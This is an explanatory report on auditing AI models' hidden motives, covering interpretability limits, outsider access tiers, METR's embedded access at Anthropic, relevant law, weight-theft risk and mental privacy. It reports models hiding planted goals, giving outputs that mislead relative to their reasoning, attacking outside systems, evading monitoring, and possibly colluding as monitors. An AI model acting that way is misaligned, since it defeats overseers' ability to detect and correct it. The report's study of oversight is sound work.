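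Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that it used to focus mainly on breaking networks into interpretable parts to fully understand how they work, and that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. He attributes the change mostly to the company's needs, which are to catch bad behaviour during training and use, to find out why models attacked real people and systems, and to make up for what models' written reasoning no longer shows. The team is continuing some basic research, including on how training shapes a model's later behaviour.

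One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to these changes, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who insist on a foreseeable benefit will miss the most important discoveries. The team had already accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many do, because they enjoy that work.

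*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that when interpretability has to beat black-box methods that need fewer resources on today's tasks, the research that survives is whatever wins the comparison, which may not be what produces understanding. This objection seems stronger when a principal wants to certify a good motive than when she wants to catch a bad one. She can catch a bad motive with any tool that works, even if nobody knows why it works, but to certify a good one she needs to know what the tool would miss, and she can't learn that from a high score on current tasks.

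### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda wrote in his essay the following month that he had once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but no longer did.

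Amodei and Nanda set different standards, so their positions are not exact opposites. Amodei aimed to find most problems. Nanda was writing about superintelligent systems, and by high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that found six problems out of ten would meet Amodei's goal, read generously, but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

As of December 2026, even the easier standard looks far off for hidden motives. Anthropic's auditor found a planted goal in no more than 15% of attempts when it couldn't search the training data. But "most model problems" includes many that are easier to find than hidden motives, and the narrower tools that Lindsey's team is now working on could help meet the target without anyone fully understanding a model.

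Nanda argues that people who distrust a model's words and conduct, because a deceptive model could fake both, often forget to ask whether interpretability has equally serious flaws. He would still use it, combined with other imperfect methods that make different errors. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 20% of bad actions and a monitor that reads its activations misses 40%. If their errors are independent, only 8% of bad actions get past both, but if the second monitor misses everything the first one does, 20% still get through.

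Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead".

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A well-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

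In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is roughly 90%, though there he counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately.

Some OpenAI employees greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers it important work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

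If Cammarata is right, translation will be much easier than most of the field had assumed, but checking every combination of neurons would still be hard. Nanda objected that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is silly, but the number of possible combinations is a real problem. A model with five million neurons has about 12.5 trillion pairs of them, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would also still have to work out what the model is trying to achieve.

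Nanda's largest reservation about his own pessimism is that he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on the problem. They might inspect every component of a sparse autoencoder in detail, which no human team has time to do. Cammarata's AI-assisted audit may be an early example. But Nanda expects this help to introduce its own errors, and someone would have to check the AI systems that did the inspecting.

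## Who can look inside an AI system, and what can the public verify?

Anthropic produced most of the readings of Claude's activations described so far, and it also built the models and decided what to publish about them. A principal who suspects a company of judging its own product too leniently will want an outsider to look, but what the outsider can learn about a model's motives depends on what the company lets them see.

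### Six levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which is partial and might include some of the activations, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and internal test results. They treat outside-the-box access separately because someone can have a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained it.

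Dividing access into finer categories helps when checking motives. The last column of the table covers leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

| What an outsider gets | What it can help to answer | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How does the model behave when I test it? | Anyone |
| Unfiltered reasoning | What reasons does it write down before it acts? | Developers; the UK AI Security Institute and METR, for some models |
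| Fine-tuning (further training) | Can a little more training bring out a goal or an admission? | Developers; paying customers, for some models |
| Activations | Does it represent an aim that it doesn't write down, and does changing that alter what it does? | Developers; perhaps METR at Anthropic |
| Weights | The same questions, using tests the developer hasn't approved | Developers |
| Training records | What did training reward? | Developers; METR has seen some of Anthropic's |

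An outsider can use the public interface to test a model in as many situations as she can think of. Casper and colleagues object that the possible inputs are far too numerous to cover, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends such black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because it is easy to repeat, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system really behaves. That last advantage is smaller when testing for motives, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

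Ordinary users can't even run the best black-box tests, because a chatbot's website doesn't let them have the model continue text outside the chat format or rerun it from an edited transcript. The most successful tool in AuditBench used the first method, and the people who investigated Mythos 5 used the second.

Some companies also show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has read the reasoning itself for some models, so it could compare that reasoning with their outputs. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its reasoning. Nobody could have found this from the outputs alone, and a summary might have left out the reasoning that showed an output was misleading.

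AISI's *Incident Report* in August doesn't specify whether the institute's staff had read Mythos 5's raw reasoning or a summary, so the claim that they at first saw only summaries is unconfirmed. By October they were analysing the raw reasoning, according to The Indian Express.

Fine-tuning lets an outsider change a model without seeing its weights. OpenAI has sold this service for GPT-3.5. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but fine-tuning on a few new examples can bring them back, so Casper and colleagues recommend it as a way to look for dormant abilities. An outsider looking for motives could instead repeat the honesty training that made GPT-4.1 admit to secret objectives, but would have to check that this training had not created the behaviour it appeared to reveal.

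Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of examining activations with the example of a model that might pander to people's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. This reasoning is sound, but the condition will rarely hold, because a model needs to represent a user's politics just to understand what they have written. A classifier can also fail because it is badly built. More recent experiments, such as AuditBench, have also found less benefit from white-box tools than one might have expected in 2024.

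Having a copy of the weights adds little to what an auditor can do. Every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list can run on the developer's own servers, as long as the developer agrees to run whatever code the auditor sends. They call this "de facto white-box" access. A copy mainly gives the auditor independence, since she can try an experiment without asking permission or revealing what she suspects.

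Training records may be more useful than either. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams that could search the training data found the model's hidden goal, and the team without that access failed. Anthropic also disclosed in August that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their chain of thought, which the company works hard to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning needs to know about this mistake, but an outsider with only the finished model would have had great difficulty discovering it. In its own inquiry, the UK institute said that written reasoning couldn't establish exactly what drove Mythos 5, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about the model's training.

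### Who gets in, and on whose terms

Until recently, outsiders saw very little. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) listed all the access and information that third parties were known to have received. These third parties had tested models through an interface, including versions trained to refuse nothing, and had read some of the models' reasoning and some private documents. They had also received private assurances from companies and interviewed one member of staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators usually had days rather than weeks, and often couldn't verify what companies told them.

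AISI has some of the best access of any government body. As a trusted testing partner, it can have a developer's safety filters switched off. But its access depends on voluntary agreements, which companies can refuse. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report recounted in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute's researchers later included the model in their October study, but the refusal meant they couldn't warn anyone before the launch.

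The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models with companies' cooperation. In July the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), according to UK AISI.

Anyone with enough computing power can record an open-weight model's activations, steer the model and train it further, which is why researchers developed many of the tools in this report on such models. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the developer rewarded during training, so even an open-weight model can come without a record of how it was trained.

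METR has gradually gained more access to the leading companies than other independent evaluators have. To review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) reported in March that a staff member, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. He found several new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the company's main claims about sabotage. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. One of its headings was "motive", meaning why an AI agent might try to cause harm inside the company that built it.

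### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised something similar. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It may well include the interpretability tools Anthropic used on Mythos 5, but reports of the terms don't mention activations.

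METR has unusually broad freedom to publish. It doesn't need approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may also tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR was the only evaluator with this level of access when the scheme began. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can still publish freely, while those in the lowest will carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

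Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He has a point about volume, since Anthropic's search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 600 working years to finish. In practice they would have to use AI to choose what to read, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If the outside team also used Claude, it would be relying on the system it was investigating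 to select the evidence.

Bank inspectors also have a legal right to be there, while METR has access only with Anthropic's permission. Nothing in the reported terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic and METR can extend METR's separate eight-week investigation of the 2026 attacks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

In a third project, outsiders saw a great deal but were limited in what they could publish. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its conclusions on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an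 Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That is a reasonable justification. It would also apply to findings about motives, because a full account of how a model acquired a bad aim would probably reveal how the company trains its models. The November project began before the October arrangement and had different rules, so it doesn't show how the narrower redaction categories will work.

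### What the law compels

The EU's AI Act goes further than California's main AI safety law. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets one program send requests to another.) A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

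The Act doesn't mention activations, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. A developer might dispute that reading, especially if the Commission asked for activations before trying anything less intrusive.

The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. In many cases, developers who sign it are expected to commission outside evaluations and give the evaluators adequate access, which can include access to a model's internals. But what counts as adequate depends on the case, and companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

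California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report how far they used outside evaluators, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. One kind of incident bears directly on motives. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 gives no outsider the right to inspect the model, so the developer has to discover the deception and decide that it qualifies.

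SB 53 helps the public in two less obvious ways. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so a later investigation could request it.

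Two other California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and meet independence standards. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill, as introduced, would have given auditors a right to inspect a model's activations.

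The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 promises independent evaluation, but it is voluntary. Federal law could also weaken state requirements. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei says, however, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

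Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires a developer to give outsiders a model's activations, and the accord is not binding. An outsider who wants to read a closed model's internals therefore still needs the developer's permission, though the Commission could test whether its powers allow it to require access.

### Who keeps the file

When an American official comes under suspicion, the government already has her clearance file. Inspectors general have a statutory right to see their agencies' records, and two of them used that right to review how Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes had escaped detection. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed how Aldrich Ames had. The public saw only parts of these files, but the people who read them on its behalf worked outside the offices that had made the mistakes.

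Companies also carry out some background checks for the government. In 2014 the Justice Department accused one contractor, USIS, of passing off at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished. A former employee had exposed the practice. But the government owned the files, so it could review them.

A government ministry that uses a closed AI model can keep the transcripts of its own work, but the developer keeps the weights and training records. This is similar to hiring Montes through a staffing agency that held every record of her past and decided which pages the Defense Department could read. The department would surely have refused those terms. A large customer could make inspection a condition of purchase, which might get results sooner than legislation.

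Oversight of human officials has weaknesses too. An inspector general has a right to an agency's records only while she holds the job, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A legislature controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate. Still, an agency that refused to hand over records would be violating a legal duty, and outsiders could challenge the refusal. Anthropic had no comparable duty when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before the model's release.

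### The case against opening the doors

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief with a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and rivals could learn secrets from the training records that were expensive to develop. Every new organisation with access gives attackers another way in. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised people reached the restricted Mythos model through an outside contractor. Evaluators are targets too. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

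Evaluators can also cause harm. AISI had turned off the safety filters and left internet access on when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, and Anthropic's own four incidents took place in an outside partner's test environments. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor every run live.

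These dangers come mostly from letting a model act. Checking its motives is often safer, because an inspector can feed a finished transcript back through the model and record the activations without the model taking any new action. Steering and reruns produce new behaviour, but the inspector can run them in a simulated environment, as Anthropic did.

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is not enough to prevent theft. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements could allow an outsider to reconstruct them. Suppose a unit in a network has two inputs and two secret weights, w₁ and w₂, and an inspector can see the inputs and the unit's total before any negative value becomes zero. If inputs of 2 and 3 give −2, and inputs of 1 and 1 give −0.5, she can write:

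2w₁ + 3w₂ = −2

w₁ + w₂ = −0.5

The only solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1, so she has stolen both weights without seeing them. Doing the same for a unit with 8,192 inputs would take 8,192 suitably varied examples, which isn't many for a computer.

A secure system would therefore need to limit what leaves the developer's servers. It could compute a probe's score or a description of an activation there and send out only the result. Casper and colleagues also suggest giving auditors a mock model to practise on, then having the developer run the finished tests on the real one. They acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is secure, flexible and comprehensive, and they recommend a process for settling disputes when a developer refuses a request. A research facility led by David Bau, one of the paper's authors, already lets researchers run remote experiments on the internals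 of open-weight models.

Alternatively, inspectors can examine the model at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely read companies' secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. METR has a similar arrangement, with desks at Anthropic. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than outside inspectors, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

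Together, these remedies answer the objection to giving a few vetted inspectors access much better than they answer the objection to publishing everything. A company could reasonably refuse to send its model's weights to fifty universities, but it is hard to see why it couldn't let a government inspector run a probe in a locked room.

### Trusting a reading that nobody can repeat

Most people will never run an experiment on a closed model's activations, so they have to decide whether to believe someone who has. That person's record is one thing they can judge. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of a company's sound safety claims and also 90% of its unsound ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident in a claim should be only about 51% confident after the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer approved just 30% of unsound claims, that confidence should rise to 76%.

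METR has shown that it is willing to criticize an AI company's work. In May 2026, it published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company doesn't pay it. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review, which is somewhat reassuring.

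Reviewers can also vouch for what the public isn't allowed to see. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions before publishing its review in March. Anthropic says it asks all reviewers of its risk reports, internal and external, to comment on the redactions. These reviews make it harder for a company to use secrecy as an excuse to hide bad news, though readers still can't check the missing evidence themselves.

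Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others can build on its analysis. Anyone can read the transcript and judge the model's excuses for themselves. But the company offers Mythos 5 only to selected users, so most readers can't rerun the model with different evidence or look at its activations. A second team with access could do both. The British institute and Anthropic each studied Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project, and their broad agreement is stronger evidence than either report alone. Agreement on an activation reading would be less convincing if both teams had used the same tool, since they would share its mistakes.

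An inspector could also take a blind test. A third party might train ten versions of a model, plant hidden goals in five of them and ask the inspector to identify those five with the tools she plans to use on the real delegate. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The public could understand the result without seeing the models' activations. But planted goals may be easier or harder to find than goals that arise on their own in training, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that she could detect hidden goals in the real delegate.

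People would also need to know that the model they are using is the one an inspector examined. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one number in the file changed. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights, but a later inspector could use it to confirm that she had the same file. Someone would still have to check that the company's servers were running that file for customers.

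Perhaps the best solution is for an inspector to publish forecasts based on her readings of a model's internals, such as how a model motivated to please its grader will treat work the grader never sees. Anyone with access to the public interface could then set up such tasks and check whether she was right. A few surprising forecasts that came true would be good evidence that her tools were detecting something real. The public would still have to rely on her for predictions about situations that nobody outside the company can stage, such as giving the model access to its own weights.

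## Should the mind of a delegate be open to inspection?

Companies limit access to their models' internals to protect trade secrets and prevent theft. Most people would object to having their own minds read for a different reason, which is that their thoughts are nobody else's business, even if the reader kept them secret. A principal who wants to examine her delegate's motives has to consider how far that objection applies to someone with power over others, and whether it applies to an AI system at all.

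### What the law protects in a person

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict religious practice for reasons such as public safety, but they may not restrict thought. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said in *CCPR General Comment No. 22* (1993) that this protection has no exceptions, even in a public emergency, and that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts".

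It is less clear what the right covers. Ahmed Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as a UN special rapporteur, found that more than 100 national constitutions recognise it but that courts seldom rule on it. He set out four things it might include:

- freedom not to reveal one's thoughts;
- freedom from punishment for them;
- freedom from improper attempts to alter them;
- a duty on governments to create good conditions for thinking.

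AI researchers routinely do to models what the first three would forbid governments from doing to people. They read activations, penalise models for unwanted behaviour, and steer or retrain them.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a thought. The legal scholar Nita Farahany told Shaheed's inquiry that thoughts have rich content, unlike emotions, inclinations and preferences. By her definition, an inspector who detected only that an official was greedy might not have read a thought. Others would include diaries and search histories. That seems too broad for an absolute right, because police could then never read a suspect's diary, even with a warrant.

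Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody has to be a witness against himself in an American criminal case, but this privilege covers only some kinds of evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), a doctor had taken the defendant's blood on a police officer's orders, although he objected. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction for drunk driving. It held that the privilege covers testimony and other communication, including a nod of the head, but not physical evidence such as blood or fingerprints. The blood test wasn't covered because its result didn't depend on anything he communicated.

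A polygraph is harder to classify, since it measures the body to learn what a person knows. The Court remarked that lie detector tests may produce responses that are "essentially testimonial", and that compelling someone to take one would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". It didn't have to decide the point, because Schmerber hadn't taken one. A brain scan would raise the same problem. Blood flow in the brain is physical evidence, like blood from a vein, but a scan showing that a suspect recognised the murder weapon would reveal much the same as an answer to a question. Farahany argued in a 2012 law review article that physical and testimonial evidence can't be clearly separated in such cases.

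The privilege doesn't stop an employer from testing staff to decide whom to fire, so Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test. Employees can't sign this protection away in their contracts. The Act covers any similar device used to judge a person's honesty, which would probably include a brain scanner. It makes exceptions for security firms, some drug companies and investigations of specific losses.

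Federal, state and local governments are exempt from the whole Act. A supermarket therefore can't routinely test its cashiers, but the Defense Intelligence Agency could test Ana Montes. The harm a spy can do might justify this difference, but it doesn't make the polygraph any more accurate.

### The case for mental privacy

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued in 2017 that advances in neuroscience called for four new or redefined human rights. Mental privacy would protect people from others reading their brain data without consent, and cognitive liberty would let them decide whether to use brain technology at all. The other two would protect against harmful manipulation of the brain and against changes to a person's sense of who they are. In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany defines cognitive liberty more broadly, as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences,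 and counts mental privacy as part of it.

One argument for these rights is that people need somewhere to try out ideas they may go on to reject. An official who is offered a bribe might imagine taking it, feel tempted and then refuse. She has behaved well, but she could lose her job if a machine reported the temptation. Another argument is that people can't always choose what comes to mind but can usually choose whether to say it, and a machine that read their thoughts would take away that choice. Officials who knew that their superiors could read their doubts might also try to stop doubting, which would be bad for anyone who relies on their judgment.

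Farahany doesn't think mental privacy should be absolute. She accepts, for instance, that an employer may have good reason to monitor a lorry driver's brain activity for signs of fatigue, because a tired driver could kill someone. This sensible concession suggests that people with more power over others may have to accept more intrusion.

Some critics think the new rights are unnecessary. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity already provide much of the same protection, and that lawyers would do better to develop those rights. Adding to the list of human rights could also make each one count for less.

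Another objection is that the right to mental privacy is too broad. People infer each other's mental states all the time, and a clearance adjudicator who studies an applicant's debts is trying to work out what might tempt him. If every such inference violated it, vetting would be impossible. But if the right covered only measurements of the brain, it would miss cases where someone's phone revealed more about her than a scanner could. Legislators have had to choose between these two problems.

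### Brain decoding and the first neural-data laws

Brain decoders are still far from reading an official's motives. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a decoder that could roughly reconstruct a story someone was hearing in a brain scanner. When one volunteer heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Each of the three volunteers had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner to train it. A decoder trained on other people's brains did little better than chance, and volunteers could defeat one trained on their own brain by counting in sevens or naming animals.

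That need for cooperation may not last. In 2025, Tang and Huth cut the training time for a new person to about an hour. The same year, Stanford researchers used electrodes implanted in the brains of people with paralysis to decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The electrodes also picked up some words the volunteers hadn't been asked to imagine, such as numbers while they were counting shapes. The researchers tested a password that the user had to think of before the decoder would start.

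In 2021, Chile became the first country to respond with a constitutional amendment, which protects brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, then sued its American maker, Emotiv, for keeping his data. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to review the device. The ruling was mainly about consent to the storage and use of data, since such a headset can't read thoughts.

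Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's mood based on her typing. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation on neurotechnology, which also covers other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. They warned employers against using the technology to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff, but the recommendation isn't binding. The state laws mainly regulate businesses, so they would do little to protect an official whose own government wanted to scan her brain.

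### What officials give up and what they keep

Intrusive vetting is easier to justify for officials than for the public because officials ask for power over other people and can withdraw their applications. An analyst 20 years into her career is less free to withdraw, since she may have no comparable job to go to. The UN Human Rights Committee says that restricting people's access to employment can be coercion if it pressures them to change their beliefs, so a government can't justify every question by saying that applicants can work elsewhere.

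American courts have tried to separate what a government may learn as an employer from what it may use as a prosecutor. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use statements police officers had made under threat of dismissal. A year later, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, it said a city could dismiss an officer for refusing to answer narrow questions about his duties, as long as it didn't make him give up his protection against having the answers used to prosecute him.

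Officials are also protected from questions from outside their own branch of government. In 1933, the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the market agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, and a trial court let their lawyers question the secretary at length about how he had studied the evidence and which subordinates he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this questioning should never have taken place.

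The Court reasoned that the secretary's work had been close to a judge's, and that questioning a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". It added that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. It also assumed that senior officials are people of conscience who can judge a case fairly, even though the secretary had criticised one of the Court's earlier rulings in a letter to the *New York Times*.

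*Morgan* protects the office more than the person who holds it. The President could still have asked the secretary why he chose those fees and dismissed him over his answer.

The two main exceptions come from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Courts may question officials about a decision if the officials did not adequately explain it when they made it, or if there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". According to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, every federal appeals circuit recognises the bad-faith exception, but most courts asked to apply it have refused.

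A rare success came after Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided in 2018 to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and organisations sued, and a trial judge found enough evidence of bad faith to order Ross to answer questions under oath. The Supreme Court blocked that order. In a separate opinion in *In re Department of Commerce* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch called the planned trial of the secretary's mental processes "highly unusual" and would have stopped more of the inquiry.

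The challengers won anyway, using documents and the testimony of other officials. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court noted that Ross had started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights were a reason. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest in the data only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

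The court never established Ross's real reason. Conduct and testimony can show that an official's account of his motives is false without disclosing the true motive. A machine that read Ross's mind might have revealed his real reason, but the judges had refused even to let lawyers question him.

### Does an AI system have a claim to privacy?

The reasons for *Morgan* don't apply easily to an AI delegate. An investigator who replays a transcript and records the activations takes up none of the delegate's time, and a developer that inspects its own model isn't interfering with another branch of government. But if an AI system helps a minister weigh the arguments for a decision, its activations might reveal what the minister privately thought. A court that ordered their release would be getting around the rule, so the minister, rather than the AI, would have a claim to protection.

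The simplest argument against giving the AI system its own claim to privacy is that if it has no experiences or interests, reading its activations wrongs no one. The history of freedom of thought also suggests a difference between AI delegates and people. Shaheed recounts that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights were thinking of governments that suppressed dissidents, scientists and free thinkers. An AI system with authority over people's benefits or bank accounts is more like those governments than like the dissidents.

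The argument on the other side starts from uncertainty about whether AI systems matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) urges companies to prepare for systems that may, and says companies could err by neglecting a system that has interests or by protecting one that has none. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) then asked whether AI safety and AI welfare are in conflict. They found a moderately strong tension, because developers confine, watch, deceive, alter and shut down their models, and doing this to a person would require a very strong justification.

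Surveillance is the item on that list most relevant to inspection. Secretly reading a person's diary can wrong her even if she never finds out, so a probe might wrong a model that doesn't notice it. But much of the harm surveillance does to people comes from fear, embarrassment and the loss of a private life outside work, and it isn't obvious that a model can suffer any of these. If models do have interests, some inspection methods are more troubling than others. A probe only reads a computation that has already happened, whereas rerunning a threatening scenario 1,000 times might cause 1,000 episodes of something like distress.

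An AI system also can't turn the job down, so the main justification for vetting officials, that they consent to it, doesn't apply. Even if the system said it consented, its developer would have trained it to give that answer.

People disagree about what would give a system interests. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes the view that moral standing depends on real goals or desires and doesn't require subjective experience. If that is right, an inspector who proved that a model had its own real aims would also have found evidence that it had interests, which would weaken the case for having inspected it. The survey also records the opposing worry that people will never grant AI systems rights that burden humans unless humans also benefit, so that welfare is best pursued through safety measures that help both sides.

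Inspection could be one such measure. Models learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so someone who wants to know whether a model suffers can't rely on what it says and would want to look at its internals. Better readings might also let developers use fewer deceptive tests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that states resembling welfare, if models have them, will affect how models behave whether or not the states matter morally. A developer that cared only about safety would then still need to look for them.

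*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers often use one model to monitor another, and that a monitor might have a motive to shield its fellow models if it believed surveillance harmed them. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown that concern for other models' welfare leads to such collusion in current systems.

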